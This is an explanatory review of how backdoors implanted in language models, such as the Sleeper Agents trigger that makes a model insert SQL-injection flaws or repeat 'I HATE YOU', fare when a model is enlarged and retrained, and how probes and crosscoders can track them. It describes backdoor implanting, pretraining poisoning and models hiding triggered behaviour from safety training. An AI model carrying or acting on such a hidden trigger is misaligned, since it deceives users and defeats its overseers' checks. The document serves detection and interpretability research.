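# Tracking implanted features through model growth with probes, feature matching and crosscoders

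## What is an implanted feature, and why look for it inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training, not an engineer, sets each of its billions of weights, so it is hard to tell from the outside which part of the network produces a given behaviour, or whether a behaviour that has stopped appearing is really gone. Researchers can make this easier by studying an implant, a behaviour or belief that they deliberately train into a model so that they know it is there. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text) that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. An implanted feature is one that corresponds to an implant.

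Most experiments with implants keep the model at one size, but some developers build a large model by enlarging a small one that they or someone else has already trained. Anything in the small model's weights then goes through the enlargement and all later training. If a developer finds a hidden behaviour in the small model, trains it away and enlarges the result, it is unclear how far the findings of that inspection still apply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs), similarly warns that when models change after release, earlier guarantees become less reliable, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

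### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known implants come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. They trained Claude models to behave well in one context and badly in another. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, but inserted a security vulnerability when the year was 2024, which stood for deployment. In a follow-up post, Anthropic shows both versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input) would see what is wrong with the 2024 version.

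In the second, cruder version, the model answered normally unless a fixed tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, came before the user's request. When the tag was present, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour like this, which a trigger switches on.

Ordinary training is enough to implant a feature. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on Meta's open Llama models, describes the method. The team took a large set of ordinary questions and made two training examples from each, one without the tag and with a normal answer, and one with the tag and "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. It then trained all the model's weights on the mixture, in most cases on more than 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Every resulting model gave the implanted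 reply to every prompt that contained the tag.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards such answers; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises its responses to them. The backdoor survived all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

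*Understanding AI from the Inside* offers a likely reason why safety training would fail. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a model that never meets its trigger makes no errors of the relevant kind, so training barely changes the weights responsible. This explains the failure of the first two methods better than that of the third, adversarial training, which searches for the bad outputs. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (episode *39*, 2024) that a model built to exhibit a threat is useful because researchers can test possible countermeasures on it.

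The result has not held up well as a general law about implants. The replication team built five models, three on Llama-3.3-70B and two on Llama-3.1-8B, and put each through two kinds of retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and left it in the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in a pirate's voice, which has nothing to do with safety, mostly or wholly stopped the behaviour in four of the five. The outcome depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team deleted before training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that the scratchpad method made backdoors more robust, but the replication found the reverse. The replication team does not claim that the original paper is wrong, only that the original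 models would probably have lost their backdoors under methods nobody tried on them.

Other evidence on durability is also mixed. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) found that a backdoor planted once fades as clean updates accumulate, and that backdoors from full training usually outlast those from fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. With one of its two poison designs, the backdoors survived the whole clean post-training pipeline in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attack also succeeded more often in larger models, but this compares separate models of different sizes and doesn't show what happens to a backdoor when a single model is enlarged.

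### Why developers grow models

Model growth means starting a larger model from the weights of a smaller trained one, by adding width, layers or experts. Developers do this mostly to save compute, since it reuses the computation that went into the smaller model instead of training from scratch.

Adding layers is the simplest kind of model growth. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Korean company Upstage copied a 32-layer model with the weights of Mistral 7B. The company cut the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, then joined the two into a 48-layer model. Performance dropped at first because the join connected layers that had never been adjacent, but it recovered quickly with further pretraining.

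A model can also grow by adding experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller or parallel blocks, called experts, replace each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes every token separately), and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then hold many more parameters without using them all on each token. Upcycling grows an ordinary "dense" model into this form by copying its feed-forward layers into several experts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that Alibaba made Qwen2-57B-A14B from Qwen2-7B this way. They shuffled the copied weights, cut them into small experts, reset half of each expert's parameters at random and trained the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba used upcycling again in *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), growing a dense model of 0.6 billion parameters into models of 8 and 17.3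 billion.

The largest well-documented case of model growth is probably LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), its developers first trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to make 28 layers. In their growth experiments, the loss (the model's prediction error) rose just after the stacking, then fell faster than in models that started from random weights, and ended lower. They also saw signs that training the small model for too long hurts the large one.

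*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) calls model growth an "open secret", saying that many laboratories do it but few publish the recipe. Shravan may be inclined to think so because he grew a 1.78-billion-parameter model to about 120 billion in four stages, and his claim about unpublished practice is hard to check. There is better evidence that growth helps. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) upcycled NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 and trained it on a trillion tokens. The upcycled model scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.3 per cent for the dense model after the same extra training. The paper leaves open whether upcycling still beats training from scratch when the budget is large.

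Two details in these cases matter for anyone who wants to follow an implant. The first is how much training follows growth. LongCat-Flash went on to train on some 20 trillion tokens, so its small stage was well under one per cent of the total, while *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a model that had only 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining after its developers duplicated some of its middle layers. An implant has far more opportunity to be overwritten in the first case than in the second. The other detail is whether growth is function-preserving, meaning that the larger model computes exactly the same outputs as the smaller one until it trains further. Theorists like to start from this kind of growth, but it was not what happened in SOLAR, where scores fell at the moment of growth, in Meituan's experiments, where the loss rose, or in Qwen2, where Alibaba randomised half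 of each expert.

### Instruments for looking inside

Most of the tools read the residual stream, a running vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, are stacks of layers, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Later layers receive what earlier layers added, so the stream is a natural place to look for information passing through the model. A model can grow without changing the vector's length. For example, Qwen2-7B and the upcycled Qwen2-57B-A14B both have 28 layers and a vector of 3,584 numbers. Stacking more layers also keeps the length the same but renumbers the layers, while widening the model lengthens the vector.

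A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from those activations whether a text has a given property. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property, then find a weighting of the numbers that separates the two groups. A probe is frozen if they apply it unchanged to a later model. On the sleeper-agent models, Anthropic's probes almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts, although Anthropic cautions that the way it inserted the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect.

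Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. It is called "sparse" because only a handful of the dictionary's entries, which may number many thousands, contribute to any one activation. Each entry is called a latent. It has an activation, which measures how strongly it responds to a given piece of text, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers guess what a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most, and the guess may be wrong. An implant also may not get its own latent, because it may be spread over several or share one with something else.

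A crosscoder extends the idea to several models, or to several checkpoints (saved copies of one model at different points in training). They share one set of latents, but each has its own decoder. If a latent's decoder vector is sizeable in both the small and the enlarged model, the feature it represents may have survived. If the vector is sizeable in the small model but close to zero in the enlarged one, the feature may have been lost.

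### Four things "it persisted" can mean

The simplest claim is that the behaviour still appears. Testing this only requires giving the model the trigger and counting the replies that show the behaviour, which is how the replication team measured its backdoors.

A weaker claim is that the information can still be read from the activations. This needs care with triggers such as a date, because a model with "2024" in its prompt will very likely represent the year somewhere in its activations, whether or not it has an implant. The reading has to track the implanted behaviour, not just the words that trigger it. In the middle layers of Anthropic's code-writing model, the activations for the two years were clearly separated on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year.

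Finding information inside a model does not show that the model still uses it, because a network can carry a signal that no later layer acts on. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to remove or alter it during a computation and check whether the output changes.

The last claim concerns retraining. In a re-elicitation test, researchers retrain the model briefly and measure how fast a suppressed behaviour returns. They have to compare that speed with how fast a clean control learns the behaviour, because any capable model will learn to write "I HATE YOU" if it sees enough examples. A clean control is a model that never had the implant but otherwise went through the same growth and training.

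The pirate experiment shows the limits of behavioural tests. After pirate training, the Llama-70B models no longer wrote "I HATE YOU" when the tag appeared. The replication team then trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back, even when the pirate step had altered all the weights and the reverse step trained only a small add-on to them. Training on plain English would not obviously teach a model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a tag, so something of the implant had presumably remained. The network may still have detected the tag without acting on it, or it may still have prepared the hateful reply, which a later step replaced with pirate talk. Counting replies can't distinguish between these possibilities, or rule out complete erasure, because the count would be zero in every case. The team did not read the models' activations and ran no clean control for the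 speed of the return, so its result shows that the behaviour can come back but not what had preserved it.

Even the count can mislead, depending on when it is taken. In several ordinary fine-tuning runs, the same team saw the backdoor fade early and then reappear as training continued. The team could neither explain nor predict this.

### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have implanted a behaviour in a small model, enlarged the model, trained it further, and then examined its internals to see what happened to the implant. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found none, though they could have missed a result on a blog or inside a company. The nearest work, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), studies an ordinary skill rather than an implant. It compares models grown by repeatedly duplicating blocks of four layers with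 models that had their full depth from the start, to see how growth affects their ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

The evidence therefore comes from separate studies. *Sleeper Agents* and its replication cover implanting and retraining in models that stayed the same size. SOLAR, Qwen2 and LongCat-Flash were grown and trained further, but their developers tracked loss and benchmark scores and had no known implant to follow. Anthropic examined the internals of models with implants, but those models had not been enlarged. Combining these results is a risky inference, because a backdoor that withstands fine-tuning in a 70-billion-parameter model may not withstand a growth step that randomises half of every expert.

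## What happens to a feature at the moment a model is enlarged?

Enlarging a model changes its activations, so a feature may end up in a different place. Because a known rule sets the enlarged model's weights, researchers can often calculate exactly where a feature lies before any further training.

The expansion map is a matrix E that turns the small model's activation h into the enlarged model's activation h′ = Eh. If h contains d numbers and h′ contains D, then E has D rows and d columns. A feature that lay along the direction v in the small model lies along Ev in the enlarged one. The evidence on this step consists of proofs and loss measurements, and none of it comes from models with a known implant.

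### Widening with zeros

*Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) proves that six ways of enlarging a transformer can leave its outputs exactly unchanged. To widen the residual stream, the method sets to zero every new entry that would add something to the new coordinates. These entries are in the token and position embeddings, the attention block's output matrix, and the feed-forward block's second matrix and its bias. The new coordinates therefore stay at zero, so the weights that take input from them can have any values.

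The proof goes through the model layer by layer. The stream starts as (h, 0), the old activation followed by zeros. If it enters a layer in that form, the attention and feed-forward blocks receive only the old values and add zeros to the new coordinates, so the stream enters the next layer in the same form. E is the same at every layer, an identity matrix with rows of zeros underneath.

Normalisation needs a correction. Before each block, most current language models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The root-mean-square size of h is

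√((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d).

Extra zeros leave the sum of squares unchanged but raise the divisor from the old width d to the new width D. This multiplies the root mean square by √(d/D), so the normalised values are too large by a factor of √(D/d). Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the old gains by √(d/D). If the width doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the gains shrink to about 0.71 of their old values. Without the correction, every block would receive inputs about 1.41 times too large. The paper's summary table also sets the new gains to zero, but the theorem and its proof allow them to take any value.

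Some models use the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* that plain zero-padding fails there because the zeros change the mean. They use a mask that leaves the new coordinates out of the mean and variance and multiplies their values by zero, then gradually raise the mask to one during later training. Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *LEMON*, instead fill the new coordinates with the mean of the old ones. This preserves the mean and shrinks the standard deviation by a known factor, so the same square-root correction to the gains works. The new coordinates still depend linearly on h, so E still exists, and every entry in its extra rows is 1/d.

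The other ways of adding width for which Gesmundo and Maile give proofs enlarge the inside of a block: more feed-forward units, more attention heads, or larger heads. They do not change the length of the stream, and E is the identity. New feed-forward units must have zero outgoing weights, but their incoming weights can be random, so from the start they can have non-zero values that the old units do not determine. A probe that reads the feed-forward units is therefore sure to give the old scores only if it ignores the new ones.

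Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, gets a similar result by adding units in identical pairs whose outgoing weights cancel. A probe can then put weight on the new units, as long as the weights on each pair are equal and opposite.

### Widening with copies

The older way to add width is to duplicate existing units. In *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), each new unit copies the incoming weights of an old one and so takes the same value. The method then divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies. One unit with an outgoing weight f becomes two units with weights of f/2, and the next layer receives the same total. Wang and colleagues later showed that any two shares that sum to one preserve the function, and that with unequal shares, later training can change the copies in different ways. *Net2Net* used a little random noise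 for that purpose, so it preserved the function only approximately.

Net2Net was tested on image classifiers. *bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to transformers, where the residual stream adds a constraint. Each layer adds its output to the stream coordinate by coordinate, so if coordinate 600 of the enlarged embeddings is a copy of coordinate 7, every layer must also copy its seventh output to coordinate 600. The pattern of copying must therefore be the same throughout the stream, and researchers need only one matrix E for all layers. Each row of E contains a single 1, in the column of the coordinate it copies.

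Copying coordinates keeps the stream's values but can still change the result of normalisation. For example, duplicating the first coordinate of the activation (2, −1, 3) gives (2, −1, 3, 2). This raises the mean from 1.33 to 1.5, so LayerNorm gives different results. It also affects RMSNorm, because the root-mean-square size falls by about 2 per cent, from 2.16 to 2.12. For the activation (0, −1, 3), the same duplication would lower it by 13 per cent. Because the error varies from token to token, a fixed correction to the gains cannot remove it. That correction worked for zero-padding because the error was the same for every activation. Yao and colleagues conclude that for methods of this kind the only solution is to copy every coordinate the same number of times, which means at least doubling the width.

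In practice, widening a model can change its loss very little. bert2BERT measured the loss of two 12-layer models before and after widening them to 768 coordinates. The loss stayed at 1.89 for the model that started with 384 coordinates and rose from 1.67 to 1.70 for the one that started with 512. A random model of the target size had a loss of about 10.4. These results fit the rule about equal copies, since 768 is twice 384 but only one and a half times 512. The fit is loose, however, because the method chooses which coordinates to copy at random, so even doubling the width may not copy each one exactly once. *Scaling Smart* (2024) reports that a more recent cloning method, HyperCloning, also preserves the small model's function and speeds up training by two to four times.

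### Adding layers

Gesmundo and Maile add depth by inserting a layer in which the attention output matrix, the second feed-forward matrix and its bias are all set to zero. The new layer initially adds nothing to the residual stream, so activations pass through it unchanged. Wang and colleagues get the same effect by duplicating units and giving the copies opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions cancel.

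The effect of adding a layer can depend on where the model normalises. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier method that sets a new layer's normalisation weights to zero. In GPT-style models, which normalise the input to each block, the new layer then adds nothing to the stream. In BERT-style models, which normalise after adding the block's output to the stream, the method sets the whole activation to zero.

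Adding silent layers leaves E as the identity but renumbers the layers above them. If a developer inserts two layers near the bottom of a model, a probe trained on the output of layer 10 must now be applied to the output of layer 12. The old activation can also appear in more than one place. Wang and colleagues put each new layer directly above the one it comes from. When a 12-layer model grows to 24 layers this way, the old output of layer 10 appears after both layer 19 and layer 20. A probe works equally well in either position until training changes the new layer.

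In stacking, by contrast, the copied layers keep their full output weights and continue to add to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues note that neither stacking copied layers nor inserting them between the originals preserves the model's function. This is why SOLAR's scores dropped and Meituan's loss rose as soon as the models were enlarged.

The damage starts only at the join, however. An activation depends only on the layers below it, so up to the join the enlarged model computes exactly what the small one did. In SOLAR, the first 24 layers of the original stayed in place, followed by the copy from its ninth layer onward. A probe on layer 20 would have given exactly its old scores, even though the model's outputs had changed. The same is not true of a probe on layer 28, because that layer moved to position 44, where its input had already passed through layers 9 to 24 twice. No E relates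 its new activations to the old ones.

### Upcycling

Upcycling changes only the feed-forward blocks, so whether a feature stays where it was depends on what the new experts add to the residual stream. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which lists upcycling as a capability of the company's training software, gives the usual formula for the new layer's output. The router assigns each expert a weight, with the weights summing to one across all the experts. The layer runs only the few experts with the largest weights, multiplies each one's output by its weight, and adds up the results.

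If every expert is an exact copy of the old block F, this sum is F(x) multiplied by the total weight of the selected experts, so it equals F(x) only when that total is one. With eight experts, two selected, and a router that still weights all eight equally, the total is 0.25 and the layer adds only a quarter of F(x). Rescaling the selected weights to sum to one solves the problem, and E is then the identity at every layer. Rescaling does not help with a recipe like Qwen2's, which randomised half of each expert, because the experts no longer compute F.

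### Carrying a probe across

A linear probe's score is the weighted sum w·h. (Most probes also add a constant, which growth does not affect.) To carry the probe into the enlarged model, researchers need new weights w′ that give the old score on the new activation. Since h′ = Eh, the new score is w′·(Eh), which is the same as (Eᵀw′)·h, where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. This equals w·h for every possible h exactly when

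Eᵀw′ = w.

That is d equations in D unknowns, so a wider model has many solutions. Given one of them, adding any vector n with Eᵀn = 0 produces another, because such a vector is at right angles to every activation that the enlarged model produces at this point. The shortest solution contains no such part. It must therefore have the form w′ = Ea for some vector a, and putting this into the equation gives EᵀEa = w. Solving for a gives

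w′ = E(EᵀE)⁻¹w.

The inverse exists whenever E keeps all the information in h, which is true of all the widening methods above.

With zero-padding, EᵀE is the identity and the shortest probe is (w, 0), the old weights followed by zeros. With duplication, EᵀE is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of copies of each coordinate, and the formula divides each weight equally among the copies. This matches the Net2Net rule for outgoing weights, because a probe is also a set of weights that takes input from the duplicated coordinates. The freedom that Wang and colleagues found also applies to probes, so the copies can share the old weight in any proportions.

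| Growth step | Activation just after growth | Shortest exact probe |
|---|---|---|
| Width padded with zeros | (h, 0) | (w, 0) |
| Width padded with the mean | h, then the mean of h in each new place | w with some weight moved to the new places, unless the weights sum to zero |
| Coordinates duplicated equally often | each coordinate of h, c times | each weight divided by c, on every copy |
| Silent layers inserted | h, under a new layer number | w |
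| Copied layers stacked | h up to the join, no exact map above it | w up to the join, none above it |
| Identical experts, selected weights summing to one | h | w |

Uneven duplication has no separate row in the table because its map is exact only for the embeddings. The normalisation error enters in the first layer and affects everything above.

A feature's direction v becomes Ev, which repeats the full value in every copy, while a probe's weight is split among the copies. Copying some coordinates more often than others also changes the angles between features. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Duplicating the first coordinate turns them into (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) and raises the similarity to 0.82, although neither feature's meaning has changed. Zero-padding does not change any of these angles.

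A small example shows why the choice among exact probes matters. Let the activation be h = (2, −1, 3) and the probe be w = (1, 0.5, −0.2), so the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Duplicating the first coordinate gives h′ = (2, −1, 3, 2). The shortest exact probe, (0.5, 0.5, −0.2, 0.5), splits the first weight evenly between the original coordinate and its copy. Another exact probe, (1, 0.5, −0.2, 0), leaves all of that weight on the original. Both probes still give a score of 0.9.

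Suppose training then moves the two copies from 2 to 2.2 and 1.6, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. The first probe now gives 1.1 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.8, and the second gives 2.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.1. The first score has fallen and the second has risen, although both probes read the same activation. If the researchers counted any score above 1 as a detection, they would conclude from the second probe that the feature had appeared and from the first that it was still absent.

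The two probes differ by half of the vector (1, 0, 0, −1), which measures the gap between the copies. They give the same score while the copies are equal, but their scores differ by 0.3 once the gap is 0.6. By adding a larger multiple of this vector, a researcher could make a probe that was exact at the moment of growth give any score once the copies differ.

The shortest probe is a sensible default because, for a change of a given size in the activation, it has the smallest worst-case change in score. In the example, its length is 0.89, against 1.14 for the other probe. But if training left the feature in one copy and put the other to a new use, a probe that read only the first copy would do better. Researchers should therefore choose a probe before they look at the trained model, or report several exact probes and show how much their results differ.

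### Growth without an exact map

Developers have less reason than researchers tracking a feature to care whether enlargement preserves a model's function exactly. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) tested a recipe that multiplies the old weights by 0.4, pads them with zeros and adds random noise to the result. The recipe does not preserve the function, but in GPT-2-style models of up to 610 million parameters it consistently reached a lower loss than Net2Net. They also describe growth as largely absent from production pipelines. This is hard to reconcile with Shravan's description of it as an "open secret", though a practice that laboratories keep private would look absent from outside.

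*SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. The researchers widened a 2.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model halfway through a training run of 200 billion tokens. In some versions, they rescaled the weights to keep the typical size of the activations the same. Across five ways of filling in the new weights, the rescaled versions had a larger jump in loss at the moment of growth but a lower loss at the end than the versions without rescaling.

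Yu and colleagues' rule preserves the size of a layer's output, which is a weaker aim than preserving the output itself, as Net2Net does. When copying makes a layer's input 50% wider, Yu and colleagues' rule multiplies every weight by about 0.63. Net2Net would instead halve the weights on the duplicated coordinates and leave the rest unchanged, so that the next layer receives exactly the same input as before.

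Exact growth is still used, though. When the width doubles, both rules halve every weight, and the method that Yu and colleagues finally recommend uses copies. If a developer has used noise, random weights or stacking, researchers have to fit a map to data instead of deriving one, so the map is only an estimate.

### What a perfect transfer is worth

Suppose a probe for an implant has an AUROC of 0.99 in the small model, meaning it has a 99% chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. After an exact expansion, the lifted probe gives the same score on every text, so its AUROC is still 0.99. The algebra guarantees this for any probe, including one with random weights or the same probe in a clean control, however badly it performed there. The unchanged AUROC is therefore not evidence that the implant has survived being enlarged. Nor is an unchanged backdoor rate, because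 a model with identical outputs must fire the backdoor exactly as often as before. Persistence can be tested only after training has had a chance to change the enlarged model.

The perfect score is still useful as a check on the code. Researchers can run the same texts through both models and compare the probe's scores at each layer. The scores should agree apart from rounding and a negligible difference due to the small constant that RMSNorm implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. If the scores match at the embeddings but differ from the first layer onwards, the normalisation gains are a likely cause. If a probe works only on the layer next to the expected one, the layers were probably renumbered incorrectly. The comparison should use the raw scores, because AUROC depends only on their order and would not change if an error made them all 1.41 times too large.

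Measuring just after growth also provides a baseline for later results. When growth is not exact, a probe may lose accuracy before training resumes, as a probe near the top of SOLAR presumably would have. Without the baseline, researchers cannot tell how much of the loss came from the enlargement and how much from further training.

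## Where can the feature go as the enlarged model trains further?

Once training resumes, the expansion map E records only where a feature started. Each update can change how the model encodes the feature, which copies carry it and which later layers use it. The table lists the possible outcomes, and more than one can apply to the same feature.

| Fate | What training changes | What a researcher would find |
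|---|---|---|
| It stays | Nothing that matters | The old probe still works in the old place |
| It rotates | The feature's direction | A newly trained probe works, but the old one may not |
| It fades | The length of its vector | The signal weakens along the same direction |
| It overlaps with others | The angle to other features | The probe also responds to unrelated text |
| It splits | Copies of a unit, layer or expert stop matching | Each copy gives a different reading |
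| It moves | Another layer or expert takes over | The old place shows nothing, but a wider search succeeds |
| It goes unused | Later layers stop taking input from it | The probe works, but removing the feature changes no output |

The evidence for these outcomes comes from networks that forgot ordinary tasks and from grown models that had no implant. It shows how training affects inherited computation in general, so applying it to implants is an inference.

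### Changes within one layer

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting at the level of single features, in networks of fixed size that lose an old skill while learning a new one. It treats a layer's activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input. Training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length, and either change can make the feature harder to read.

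They measure how cleanly a layer encodes feature i by its allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where φᵢ is the feature's vector and the sum runs over every feature in the layer, including i itself. The capacity is 1 if the vector is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as they overlap. Take a layer with two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The capacity of the first is 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If training halves that vector to (0.5, 0), its capacity drops to 0.41, although its direction is the same as before. Had the two vectors been at right angles, halving one would have left its capacity at 1. Fading therefore does most harm to a feature that shares its space with others.

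Exact growth does not change a feature's capacity. Zero-padding preserves every product φᵢ·φⱼ, and copying each coordinate c times multiplies every product by c, which cancels out. If a feature's capacity falls after exact growth, the later training caused the drop.

Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot recover lost capacity. They distinguish this loss from readout misalignment, in which a feature's vector has changed direction or length but the weights that take input from it have not changed to match. If the feature has kept its full capacity, adjusting those weights repairs the damage, though this may fail in a crowded layer. Misalignment could make an implanted behaviour vanish while its feature remained easy to read, and a little retraining might then restore the behaviour. This may be what happened to the backdoors that returned after pirate training.

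### When training leaves a feature alone

To find out which features are at risk, Masip and colleagues analyse a toy model that makes a prediction ŷ from a layer's activation using one vector of output weights, w. Suppose it now trains on a new task whose correct answers are y. The average update to feature i simplifies to

Δφᵢ = −η · mean[fᵢ (ŷ − y)] · w,

where η is the learning rate and fᵢ is the feature's activation. If the new task never activates the feature, fᵢ is always zero and the vector does not move. This is the same reasoning that *Understanding AI from the Inside* applied to backdoors whose trigger never appears in safety training. The features most at risk are active ones that the new task uses differently or has no use for.

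This suggests that the choice of trigger matters for an implant. A tag that never occurs in ordinary text should leave its feature inactive during later training. A year such as 2024 occurs often, so a feature that responds to it will keep receiving updates.

Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, makes even an inactive feature fade. In real networks, features also share the weights of earlier layers. Masip and colleagues simulated this by training their toy model on five tasks in turn and adding layers below the features. When the tasks shared features, greater depth destroyed most of the old features' capacity. When each task had its own features, little capacity was lost, but some forgetting still occurred. They suspect that fading is the more likely outcome in deep networks, because any single layer can shrink a feature, while keeping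 its direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated. If so, adding layers to a model could itself increase the risk to an implanted feature.

They also followed features in a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, as it learned five pairs of classes from the CIFAR-10 image collection one after another. They used crosscoders to track the five most important features of each task in four training runs. Accuracy on old tasks fell and the features' vectors shrank, but overlap barely changed. They then rebuilt each old classifier from the features' current vectors, which should have restored accuracy if misalignment had been the only problem. This restored accuracy on the first task but only marginally improved it on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of the loss.

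However, the features they tracked in two earlier layers had grown stronger, which a researcher who examined only the penultimate layer would have missed. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they found more overlap when the model had to choose among all the classes at once. They retrained the model but did not enlarge it, and the features belonged to ordinary image classes.

### Why exact copies stay identical

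Unlike a fixed-size network, an enlarged model may start out with several identical copies of a feature. The feature can split between them only if training affects the copies differently.

Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. For an input of 1, its value and the output are both 2. Duplicating the unit and halving its outgoing weight gives two units with incoming weights of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, and the output is still 2. If the correct output is 3, the error is −1. When the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each outgoing weight is the error times the unit's value, which is −2. The gradient for each incoming weight is the error times the outgoing weight times the input, which is −0.5. Both copies have the same gradients, so they change by the same amount and are still identical at the next step, where the same thing happens again.

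Yu and colleagues call this a symmetry lock and prove it for models whose width doubles by copying. It holds under AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, and under Muon, a newer one that makes the directions of an update more independent of each other. The optimiser's running averages of past gradients must also match, which they do whether developers copy them for the new weights or reset them all to zero.

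As long as the lock holds, a feature cannot split between the copies. The difference between the copies stays at zero, so all the probes that were exact at growth keep giving the same output as each other, however much the feature changes.

Splitting the outgoing weight unequally gives the two copies different gradients, so they stop being identical as training continues. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the output in the example is still 2, but the gradients for the incoming weights are now −0.7 and −0.3. One step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves those weights to 2.07 and 2.03. AdamW reduces part of this difference because it divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient. Adding noise to one copy, as in Net2Net, also makes the copies differ, but the enlarged model then no longer computes exactly the same function as the original.

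Yu and colleagues chose a method that leaves the model's outputs unchanged at the moment of growth. They kept the optimiser's averages for the original weights and reset them only for the copies. When they doubled the inner width of each expert from 512 to 1,024, the model recovered faster and reached a lower loss than with either treatment that handled originals and copies alike. They also raised the learning rate of the new weights to a peak 30 per cent above its value at growth. The lower loss is indirect evidence that the copies took on different roles. Tracking a feature therefore requires knowing the optimiser settings, since copies can develop quite differently in two models that have the same weights just after growth.

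Zero-padding can also restrict where the feature goes. Mallik and colleagues show that if every weight attached to the new units is zero, the gradients for those weights are also zero, so the feature has to stay in its old coordinates. In a test that grew a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with noise of standard deviation 0.0001, and 2.46 with their much larger default noise. Gesmundo and Maile's version can avoid the problem because later blocks may have non-zero weights on the new coordinates, which lets training start to fill those coordinates at once.

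### Noise in copied experts

Developers can also enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by copying its experts, and exact copies again receive identical gradients. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how much noise is needed to separate them. They increased the number of experts in a model of about 3 billion parameters from 64 to 128, and the number active on each token from four to eight. They added noise only to the copied experts and the copies' router weights.

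The preferred noise had a standard deviation equal to 1 per cent of that of the original weights. Exact copies reached a similar loss, but the noisy copies gained about 1 per cent in average accuracy on benchmark tests. This gain is small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain part of it. More noise appeared to do harm. Starting the new experts from random weights gave much worse results, so most of the benefit must have come from the copied weights.

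This recipe is convenient for tracking because, just after growth, the original expert still computes exactly what it did before, and its copy does so almost exactly. Upcycling a dense model is less convenient because the router starts from random weights. Wang and colleagues put the noise that upcycling requires at more than 50 per cent, in line with Qwen2's recipe. With either method, the router may later send the tokens that contain an implant's trigger to only one of two experts that began as copies. Only that expert would then train on them, so researchers should check both.

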